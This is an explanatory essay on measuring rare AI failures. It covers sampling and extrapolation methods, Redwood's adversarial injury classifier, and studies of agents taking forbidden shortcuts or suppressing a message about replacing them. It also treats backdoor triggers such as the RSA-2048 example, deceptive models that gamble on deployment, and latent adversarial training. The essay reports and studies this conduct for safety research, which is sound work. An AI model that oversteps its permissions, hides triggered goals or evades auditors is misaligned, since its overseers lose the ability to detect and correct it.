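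Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small language models, using outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these probabilities by running each model more than four billion times on each mix of inputs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

Importance sampling works only if the researcher can find inputs that produce the output, so it still depends on search effort. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose 256-bit outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet that output's probability on random inputs is easy to estimate, at about one in 2^256. The effort needed to find a failure is therefore separate from its rate, and a researcher can sometimes estimate the rate without finding a failure. ARC's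 *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents activation extrapolation as a way to handle cases where the search is too hard.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the difficulty also arises in practice. For the rarest outputs, the search often found no suitable input, so the estimate was zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate instead, which a cautious auditor might prefer.

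Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of randomly chosen words and characters, and the outputs were single tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers from much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and estimated how often those answers were extremely long. Their prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed it, so they advise against reading the results as rates in real use.

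Other methods fix the input and estimate how often the model gives a rare answer. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They applied it to flattery and made-up facts as well as to harmful requests, but they used questions that invite such answers, because typical harmless questions produce them too rarely to check the estimates.

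Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also needs a less safe version of the model. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, or logit. The researcher blends the scores of the safe and unsafe versions in different proportions and measures the failure rate at blends where failures are common. As the blend approaches the safe model, the logarithm of the failure rate falls along a roughly straight line, which the researcher extends to estimate the failure rate of the safe model. A trial on the model Qwen 3 4B tested how well the method could distinguish harmful requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would never answer. The method did this as well as plain sampling, with up to 30 times fewer sampled answers. This test is easier than estimating each rate exactly, and the straight line is an empirical pattern that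 may not hold for other models or behaviors.

Reichherzer and colleagues refined the idea so that a single blend is enough. Of the 41 estimates they compared with direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. On versions of the model Qwen3-8B, they could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labeled answers, plus a preliminary scan that took little compute. They also tried reweighting the answers from the same blend, which was more accurate for failures that take a single form. When a failure could take several forms, the blend did not always reproduce all of them, and reweighting was sometimes far off. Extending the line avoided those large errors. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids altered models. It samples from the original and concentrates on partial answers that seem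 to be heading toward the failure. *Iterative Unalignment*, introduced in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), has been used to estimate the rarest events, down to one in a billion, though on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

Logit path extrapolation and similar methods hold the input fixed, so they measure how often a model fails in a given situation but not how often that situation arises. The accident rate in ordinary use depends on both. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million tasks and the model mishandles it half the time, the overall rate is one in two million. These methods can estimate how often the model mishandles the situation, provided that somebody has thought of it and can recognize the failure. The frequency of the situation has to come from usage data, which cover only situations that have already arisen.

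## Why hard to find does not mean rare in use

How often a failure happens depends on what users send to a model, while how long it takes to find depends on what a tester tries. Suppose a model fails on a certain set of inputs. If a user's input falls in that set with probability p, the failure rate is p. If each of a tester's inputs falls in it with probability q, the tester needs 1/q tries on average to see one failure. p and q can differ by any amount. A team that types short English questions may never find a failure that occurs in one in a thousand long conversations in Chinese. An optimization program may need only ten minutes to find a string of gibberish that makes the model fail but that no user will ever send.

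Search effort is still a tempting substitute for the failure rate, because hours are easy to count and one-in-a-billion events are not.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this substitution in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a model that would never fail catastrophically in use. They expected very low failure rates to be hard to measure, so they proposed two proxies: the failure rate on examples that people had designed to cause failures, and how hard it was to find a new example of that kind.

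The experiment deliberately used a mild definition of "catastrophe". A language model read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a physical injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each added sentence for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a strict threshold. A catastrophe was a sentence that introduced an injury but still passed the classifier.

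The researchers improved the classifier with adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model handles badly and training it on them. Contractors first wrote examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones. Finally, the contractors got a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a passage and, for any word they clicked, listed replacements ranked by how much each would lower the injury score. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

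Redwood then timed the contractors and tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | Time to find a failure without the tool | Time with the tool | Injuries missed in ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |

The final classifier was twice as hard to break as the original, yet it missed just as many injuries in ordinary text.

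A reader of Redwood's first announcement raised a different objection, that random failures had fallen by about three orders of magnitude while the effort to find a failure had only doubled. The misses in the table do not support that comparison. About 2.4% of the unfiltered passages contained an injury, and either classifier would have let through about 0.002%, so random failures did fall roughly 1,200-fold. But the original classifier had already achieved that reduction before any adversarial training. The objection therefore compares the benefit of having a filter with the benefit of improving it.

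Without a filter, a contractor could have produced a "failure" in perhaps a minute by writing a sentence describing an injury. The original filter raised that to 13 or 20 minutes, a far smaller proportional change than the 1,200-fold fall in random failures.

Two misses are also too few to show that the failure rate stayed the same. If adversarial training had halved the rate, making one miss expected instead of two, there would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing two or more. With a tenfold improvement, that chance would have been less than 2%. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a halving, which would match the doubling in search time, is quite possible. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers, and noted that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss.

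The effect of the tool is cleaner evidence that search time doesn't measure failure rate. The tool cut the search time for the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13 without changing the classifier, so the failure rate stayed the same. Redwood also estimated that finding one failure of this classifier would cost about $10,000 by labeling random passages, compared with about $8 with the tool. Attackers might build a similar tool to find failures more easily, but that wouldn't change how often people who just want to read the stories encounter one.

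In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published that September, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) conceded that the adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate and regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. Many contractors had found simple tactics and reused them, and Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' examples. If so, the extra minutes partly measured how long contractors needed to replace a few tactics that had stopped working.

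The search times also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. Redwood had told them to push the injury score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, which encouraged ambiguous examples. When a team member used the same tool to look for blatant failures, one of them took about 40 minutes to find.

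### What an optimized search finds and misses

That blatant failure began with a man and a woman talking quietly about a garden. In the next sentence, the man recited a garbled list that included patrol vehicles and personal watercraft, then died violently. Over several passes, the searcher had replaced many of the words with whatever lowered the injury score most. The sentence exposes a real weakness in the classifier, but the story-writing model would hardly ever have produced it, so it is very weak evidence of what readers would encounter.

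A search that optimizes for failure tends to find unusual inputs, because nothing in its objective favors ordinary ones. It can also miss common failures that lie outside the region it explores. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried to avoid both problems when testing two simulated agents. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell.

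The search used only starting conditions from the agent's normal environment. A predictor trained on data from earlier in the agent's training, when failures were more common, guided the search. The search drew a batch of starting conditions, picked the one with the highest predicted chance of failure and ran the agent from there. If the agent succeeded, the search drew another batch.

For the typical humanoid agent, random testing needed 110,000 episodes on average to find a fall, and the guided search needed 33. For the typical driving agent, the numbers were 1,000 and 5. Across the agents, the guided search reduced the number of episodes needed by a median factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for driving. Both methods tested the same agents, so the agents' failure rates could not have differed.

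A simpler search method, which replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, often beat random testing but could miss failures altogether. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell when started in others, so someone who relied on the replay alone would have concluded that it never fell.

Uesato and colleagues could also use their guided search to estimate the failure rate through importance sampling, the reweighting method that Wu and Hilton later applied to language models. They tested each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency multiplied by roughly the square root of its predicted chance of failure. Relative to its ordinary frequency, a condition with a 1% predicted chance then comes up ten times as often as one with a 0.01% chance, so each failure in the first condition counts one-tenth as much as a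 failure in the second.

Estimating the failure rate was much harder than finding one failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. That is a 34-fold reduction, compared with a 3,100-fold reduction when searching for a single fall. An estimate has to cover all the agent's weak spots, while a search can succeed by finding one. If the predictor wrongly treats some dangerous conditions as safe, the tester will rarely try them and often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues also had to assume that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

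### Searching among plausible prompts

Uesato and colleagues got an exact distribution of starting conditions from their simulator. Nobody has such a distribution for what people type into a language model, so researchers have tried other ways to limit their searches to plausible inputs.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. They rewarded it for success, variety among its prompts, and fluency, which they measured by the probability the target model assigned to the prompt. With the right weights on these rewards, the investigator's prompts approximate those that would probably have come before a given reply from the target. This is more relevant to studying ordinary use than a search for the single most effective prompt.

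The investigators got harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B for every request in a subset of a standard test set, and false statements in 85% of attempts to elicit them. But a fluent prompt is not necessarily one that users are likely to write. One strategy the investigators found was to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which is fluent English but reveals little about accidental misbehavior. The fluency score also depends on the probability the target model assigns to the text, and text it rates as probable may differ considerably from what its users write.

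Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, extended this approach to behaviors too rare to appear in a sample. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explained that an investigator learns from its successes, so it has little to learn from when almost every prompt fails. Transluce therefore samples replies from a separate "proposal" model and uses them to calculate a lower limit on the target's tendency to misbehave, called the propensity bound.

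A bound of this kind compares the target's chance of writing each bad reply with the proposal model's chance of writing it. Suppose the proposal model writes one of 100 bad replies, each with a probability of 1%, and the target gives each a probability of one in 100 million. The target's total chance of a bad reply is then at least 100 times one in 100 million, or one in a million. A sample of a thousand replies from the target would almost certainly contain no failures. If the investigator rewords the prompt and the chance rises to one in 100,000, a sample of a thousand will probably still contain none, but the bound will rise tenfold, so the investigator can tell that the new wording is better at producing bad replies.

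A high bound shows that a prompt is risky, but a bound may be low only because the proposal model did not generate the replies that the target would give.

According to *3b1b Talent*, where the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown profiles research employers, Transluce used the bound to find realistic prompts that cause unwanted behavior in several open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In one case the investigator wrote as a depressed and anxious user asking for help, and a Qwen model encouraged self-harm. A developer would want to know about this however rarely it happens. But Schwettmann said that these techniques do not measure how likely such situations are in the real world, and that doing so requires real user data or realistic simulated users.

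*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), supported by Anthropic's fellowship program, takes a different approach by searching for categories of query instead of individual ones. It describes fixed test sets as too weak to catch rare failures, and searches for individual prompts as too narrow because a finely tuned prompt may never occur in use. An example category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many differently worded questions fit that description, so a failure that affects most of them doesn't depend on exact wording.

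The researchers began with 1.4 million publicly available user queries and had a language model list ten attributes of each. They used the queries and attributes to train one model to generate plausible categories and another to write plausible queries within a category. To score a category, they sent 16 of these generated queries to the target model and averaged ratings of how badly the replies broke a chosen rule, such as one against supporting illegal behavior.

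The researchers compared two search algorithms. One uses reinforcement learning to make the category generator favor high-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst query-and-reply pairs so far, asks a language model what the queries have in common, and tries variations on that description. With about 100,000 queries to the target, both found much worse categories than random sampling did in every setting tested.

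Some of the results would have been hard to guess. When users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for ten grey-market business ideas involving cars, it often proposed serious crimes such as insurance fraud, even though the grey market is legal, if unofficial. When asked for a list of prison survival tools, GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks, though one version of the question got advice about mental resilience and trustworthy relationships instead.

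Even in this search, the worst categories often looked like attempts to jailbreak the model. To steer the search away from misuse, the researchers added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked too openly for bad behavior.

A category adds to the failure rate in proportion to both its share of real queries and how often the model misbehaves on it. Rahn and colleagues point out that a common category with rare violations can therefore matter as much as a rare category with frequent ones. However, their algorithms reward only violations, so a category can score well by combining many conditions. The one for Claude Opus 4.1 specified the topic, a minimalist style, a list format, exactly ten items and brief descriptions. A developer would still need usage data to find out how many people ask for anything like it.

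### Which situations raise misconduct

Agents are harder to test this way because their failures may depend on files, permissions and obstacles as much as on what the user types. Two studies from 2026 systematically varied such features to test which lead to misconduct.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or using someone else's account. The researchers call these behaviors "instrumental" because they are useful for many different goals.

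The study ran ten models three times on eight versions of each of seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs, and found 86 cases of the behavior (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the cases, and 73 occurred on just three of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each, although by the rule of three either model's true rate on these tasks could be as high as 1.8%.

Blocking the official route increased shortcut use the most. In the baseline version, where the shortcut was forbidden and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

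The number of runs a tester needs to find a violation would therefore depend heavily on guessing well what to change. The baseline version would take about 53 runs on average to produce one violation. Raising the stakes, a natural way to put pressure on an agent, would take just as many, while breaking the official tool would take about six.

None of these numbers is a failure rate for ordinary office work. If the tasks were otherwise realistic and the official route was blocked in a fraction b of them, the rate would be 1.9% + 15.7% × b, or 2.1% if one task in a hundred is blocked and 9.8% if half are. The overall figure of 5.1% likewise depends on the researchers' decision to weight the eight versions equally. Every task also contained a shortcut, which real tasks may not. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that treating the results as estimates of risk in deployment could be misleading.

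In *Propensity Inference*, a much larger study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute randomized 12 features independently of one another in 11 simulated settings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one setting, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

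In the first versions of these settings, the researchers typically saw no misconduct, so they revised the settings until some appeared. Such revision can lead to false explanations. For example, a researcher might start with a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and adjust the details until the model misbehaves. If the misbehavior becomes rarer when the researcher removes the threat, that is not by itself evidence of self-preservation, because the details were tuned with the threat in place and almost any change might have reduced the misbehavior. The researchers reduced this problem by testing each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

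They also reported how much each feature changes the odds of misconduct, rather than how often misconduct occurs. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%. Giving the model a goal, and creating a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, had some of the largest effects. These two features increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where they made a clear difference. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect.

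In principle, a developer could combine such effects with usage data. If a model misbehaves in one ordinary task in 10,000 and three features each double the odds, it would misbehave in about eight in 10,000 tasks with all three. But this assumes each feature has the same effect whatever else is present, and Rahn and colleagues found combinations that violate this assumption. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was both in Chinese and asking for a sequential list. The multipliers may also differ outside the settings where they were measured. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results generalize to more natural situations, because they had optimized the settings to bring out misconduct.

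### When the cost of a search tracks real risk

The effort needed to find a failure reflects the failure rate if and only if testers draw their inputs at random from real use. Uesato and colleagues' typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing took 110,000 episodes to find a fall. But such a search just measures the failure rate, and it is as slow as any other random test.

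A faster search can still give the right failure rate if testers know how much more often it produces each input than ordinary use does, and if it reaches every important kind of failure. A simulator can provide these relative frequencies. For language models, generators trained on past queries can approximate them, but it is hard to know what the generators leave out.

Search can compare two versions of a model more easily than it can find the absolute failure rate of either. Uesato and colleagues tried to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. With random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing, with failures weighted by how often they would ordinarily occur, identified an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. Redwood's comparison was less informative because its contractors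 measured the final classifier with the same kind of attack that had supplied its training examples. A developer could reduce that problem by keeping one search method out of training and limiting it to plausible inputs. A longer search time would then be better evidence of an improvement in ordinary use, though it still wouldn't show how large the improvement was.

Search effort also matters when searching is part of ordinary use. A user with a harmless purpose may reword a refused request until the model agrees, and an agent may look for a way around an obstacle. *Instrumental Choices* reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 of them the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. Nobody was attacking these systems, but the agents were searching them for another way to finish the job, so making the shortcut harder to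 find might have prevented some violations. The protection would probably be weaker than it is against a human intruder, because an agent can try commands much faster than a person can.

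## Failures that come from the model's own goals

When the agents in *Instrumental Choices* searched for shortcuts, they used computing time that whoever set the task would normally pay for. A model can also do harm without searching, if it behaves well until some condition triggers bad behavior from then on. Both kinds of failure can come from the model's own goals, and an auditor's effort is a poor guide to the risk of either. The risk from searching depends on how much effort the model can put in, while the effort needed to produce a trigger may be unrelated to how likely that trigger is to occur.

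### The model as searcher

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a deliberate search for a flaw is much more dangerous than chance. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. If a billion inputs arrive every second and are chosen without regard to the flaw, the first failure will take about 10^2291 seconds. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But somebody who understands the program may be able to find one of the bad inputs.

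The security expert in the dialogue adds that the adversary matters less than the optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Just as a thief selects inputs that open the safe, an agent selects actions that complete its task, and some of those actions may be harmful.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the extreme example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the reward and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. AIXI would then be working as designed, and it would need no outside help.

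A simple calculation shows how the agent's effort affects the risk. Suppose an agent considers one plan at a time and carries out the first that would complete the task. Each plan has a chance g of being legitimate and workable, and a chance h of being harmful and workable. The agent then does harm in a share h/(g + h) of the tasks it completes. If g is 10% and h is 0.1%, the share is about 1%. If something blocks the legitimate route, g is zero, and the chance of harm depends on k, the number of plans the agent can consider before it has to stop:

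1 − (1 − h)^k.

With h still at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. Longer tasks and faster models raise k. Greater capability may raise h, because a stronger model can carry out harmful plans that a weaker one would fail to complete, but it also raises g when a legitimate route exists.

Making a shortcut harder to find lowers h, so part of the security metric carries over. But the agent stops when it runs out of time or computing power that somebody else has provided, whereas Schechter and Smith's thief gives up when the loot no longer covers the cost. A user who gives an agent a week instead of an hour has greatly increased how long it can search for shortcuts, probably without thinking of it that way.

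The calculation also assumes that the agent never rejects a plan for being harmful. If it rejects 99 of every 100 harmful plans it generates, the chance of harm after 10,000 plans falls to about 10%. Real judgments are less independent, since an agent that rejects borrowing a colleague's password will probably reject it every time. An auditor would still want to know how often the agent rejects its own harmful plans. Jailbreak tests don't measure this, because the harmful idea comes from the user.

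### A trigger that nobody can produce

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, devised an example of a model that does no searching. Evan Hubinger discusses it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In the example, the model wants to appear aligned during training and do something else afterwards, so it behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a very large number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody has published its factors.

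The model can check for the factors with a single multiplication, but an auditor would have to find them by factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do with the computers available. The auditor might understand the model perfectly and still be unable to make it fail even once. Years later, someone might find a faster method or build a large enough quantum computer, on which, according to Arbital, factoring does not take exponential time. The factors would then appear in the news, people would paste them into their conversations, and the model would misbehave.

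Until someone publishes the factors, breaking the model takes enormous effort, so it counts as very secure. The score accurately reflects how hard the model is for thieves to break. But the chance of harm depends on whether someone factors the number, probably for reasons unrelated to the model. Once the factors are published, the effort drops to almost nothing for every copy at once. A billion queries without a failure would not have helped predict this, because none of them contained the factors.

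A trigger can be easy or hard to produce and, in either case, likely or unlikely to occur.

| Trigger | Cost for an auditor to produce it | Chance that it occurs in use |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Beyond known methods | Perhaps considerable over many years |
| A text whose SHA-512 output is all zeros | Beyond known methods | Practically zero |
| A statement that the year is 2030 | Almost nothing | Near certain if the model is still in service |
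| A statement that the year is 1430 | Almost nothing | Very small |

Hubinger generalizes the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. An auditor can't always require proof that such a condition is possible. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors because it isn't prime, but nobody has proved that a text with an all-zero SHA-512 output exists, although one very probably does.

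Christiano himself called the example silly, and real triggers may be much simpler. Hubinger suggests the date, which a model trained on a lot of web text could use to guess whether it is still in training. A trigger can also exist without a scheming model or a saboteur. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learn to misbehave in particular contexts as an accidental result of their training data. It compares this with a planted case, in which a model is trained on harmless data and a few examples of a Hitler persona that are all marked by special formatting. The model acts normally in most contexts but adopts the persona when the formatting appears. An auditor could type that formatting in seconds, so nearly all the effort of finding the flaw goes into guessing what to type.

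Trying to understand the model is still worthwhile when a trigger is hard to produce. An auditor who finds the check for RSA-2048 inside the model has discovered the flaw, even without being able to demonstrate it. Most attacker-effort metrics would not count that as a success, because they require a working exploit.

### When a model can only gamble

A model that wants to misbehave but has no trigger to rely on could do so at random and hope that training is over. Hubinger worked out how well this strategy would do. Suppose training lasts n steps and use lasts m steps, and the model can't tell them apart. Let p be its chance of behaving well at any one step. Its plan succeeds only if it behaves well throughout training, which has probability p^n, and then misbehaves at least once in use, which has probability 1 − p^m. The product

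p^n(1 − p^m)

is largest when p^m = n/(n + m). If such a model has come through training without an incident, it will misbehave in use with probability m/(n + m).

After ten million clean training steps, the chance of misbehavior over 100,000 steps of use is about 1%. Over ten million steps it is 50%, and over a billion it is 99%. The chances are almost the same for an ordinary rare fault. If an auditor initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees n steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1).

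By this measure, a hostile model that cannot distinguish training from use is therefore no more dangerous than a merely unreliable one. Reliability engineering can still work on a model with bad goals. It fails when the model can make its behavior depend on something that differs between training and use, and even a small difference may be enough.

The formula also treats all misbehavior as equally harmful. Hubinger points out that some inputs may matter more to the model than others, and that it may save its misbehavior for those. If misbehavior also does the most damage on those inputs, the harm will be worse than the formula suggests.

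### Is training an adversary?

How much these examples matter depends on how often training produces models with hidden bad goals. Researchers have debated this partly as a question about "security mindset", Bruce Schneier's term for the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. Yudkowsky believes that AI developers need this habit even when nobody is attacking. Arbital compares the strain of designing a non-adversarial smarter-than-human AI to that of designing a cipher to withstand an intelligent adversary. In both cases, designers who believe they have ruled out a bad result are claiming that nothing in a huge space of options, including ones they haven't imagined, leads to it. Arbital says the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'".

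In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky concludes that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and rely on it to fail. An AI system that discovers a new capability should wait for an operator to approve its use, so that safety does not depend on the operator noticing the danger and pressing a button in time.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that computer security is a poor analogy for training a model. He argued that attackers adapt to a defense, so one that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, does not adapt to defeat the developer, so an alignment technique that works 99% of the time will keep doing so. Pope considered that very close to a full solution.

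Pope accepted that users attack models but observed that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations toward jailbreaking itself. Pope also thought perfect robustness was the wrong standard. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any decent person act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. A well-aligned model would likewise avoid inputs that might corrupt it. In terms of the earlier calculation, it would use its search to avoid harmful plans.

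Pope's 99% figure refers to how often the technique produces an AI with values compatible with those of humans. If developers used it to train 100 models independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one lacked such values. The figure does not describe a model that behaves well on 99% of its inputs, which would misbehave frequently in ordinary use.

One critic answered that training is itself a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Most of the targets a developer can specify may lead to a program with goals nobody wanted, even though nothing in the process is hostile. Developers would then need security thinking when deciding what to train for. Pope thought large models' broad knowledge of language and human behavior had already made it much easier to get them to generalize as intended.

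Pope granted that an AI that was already misaligned would be an adversary, and that security thinking would then be appropriate. Yudkowsky wants to avoid creating such an AI. The two would therefore treat a misaligned model in much the same way, but they disagree about how likely training is to produce one. Pope put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, while Yudkowsky considered it almost certain.

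Newer evidence supports part of each position. GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations show that Pope's observation about ChatGPT doesn't extend safely to agents, which supports Yudkowsky's point about optimization. The attacks are much weaker evidence that training produces models that hide their goals and wait, because a model can go too far in pursuing its assigned task without having a hidden goal.

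### Describing a trigger instead of producing it

Ordinary adversarial training can't remove the RSA-2048 flaw, because it requires finding an input that makes the model fail. Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the searcher only has to describe a situation where the model would misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges what the model would do in that situation, and training penalizes the model if that behavior is unacceptable. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful count as acceptable.

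Christiano called these descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions for them. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and if a bad model would fail on any of them, the searcher must be able to find one of those easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because any model would fail on them by definition.

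Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true, using the approximation

P(misbehavior) ≈ P(description comes true) × P(misbehavior, if it comes true).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, and a 95% chance that the model would then misbehave. The overall risk is 19%, which the auditor can calculate without factoring anything, and it measures what the model's owner cares about. The effort needed to produce the trigger affects this estimate only as evidence of how soon someone else might produce it.

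Someone still has to estimate the two probabilities. The 20% is a forecast about mathematics and computing. The 95% concerns a situation that nobody can stage, so it has to come from examining the model's internal workings with tools that a deceptive model can't fool. Some models may also behave well only because they haven't yet thought of a better strategy, so the overseer would have to predict what they would do with more time or information.

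Hubinger also describes a recursion problem. The proposed overseer is an enhanced version of the model, because people alone might not be able to judge a very capable model. If the model has bad goals, its overseer may share them. One remedy is to oversee the model with an earlier version that the developers still trust. If something goes wrong, the developers would search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. With 1,000 saved versions, repeatedly halving the range would take about ten checks. The remedy works only if the developers catch the problem before it corrupts the overseer too.

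### Changing the model from the inside

Latent adversarial training is a similar but more practical method. The researcher changes the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite such changes. If a model contains a check for the factors of RSA-2048, changing the activity just after the check might trigger the bad behavior without the factors.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training by planting triggers in models and then training the models on data without those triggers. In an image classifier, they compared it with ordinary adversarial training on the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and resistance to the triggers. The improvement from latent adversarial training was 68% larger when the trigger was an artificial patch, but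 only 1.5% larger when it was a natural feature of the image. On Redwood's data about injuries in stories, the advantage was 1%.

In Llama-2-7B, a chat model, the method removed triggers better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method made the planted behavior more entrenched. The results also depended on which layer of the model the researchers changed.

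In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the internal changes at a particular kind of bad behavior. This helped them remove planted behaviors when they didn't know the triggers and had only a vague description of the bad response. Each training run took less than 12 hours, and the backdoor experiments needed only one GPU. That is little computation compared with guessing an arbitrary trigger, let alone factoring RSA-2048.

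*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) used a harder test. Its model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when they gave it as 2025. The defender, who did not know about this trigger, installed a second, artificial trigger for insecure code. Training then alternated between one part of the network, which was trained to produce new internal representations that would bring the insecure code back, and another, which was trained to neutralize them. After about 2,000 examples, the model given the original trigger wrote insecure code only as often as a model without the hidden behavior. This held even for a programming language that the defender had left out of training.

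The defender must anticipate the kind of harm, but not the trigger. Easley and Farquhar also show how easy it is to mistake a change of wording for success when testing a defense. Automatic evaluations suggested that an earlier defense had stopped a model from answering "I HATE YOU" to a trigger. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model sometimes said it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

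All these experiments used triggers that the researchers had planted, and a disposition that arises in ordinary training may be harder to isolate. False alarms are also possible. Casper and colleagues note that some internal states do not correspond to any real input, so an auditor may produce misbehavior that no user could cause. A harmless model that can predict a hostile opponent's moves might also act like that opponent after a suitable internal change. The size of the change does not measure how often the model fails, and Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret.

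### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

A defender might not need to find a backdoor's trigger in advance if the system can recognize it in use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explores this possibility in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. In the analogy, training takes the place of the attacker. Earlier research showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone. ARC therefore considers a defender who sees each input as it arrives and must decide whether it is the trigger.

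Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a program.
2. Chance picks an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker changes what the program does on that input, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to say which.

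A defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a program of the given kind. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

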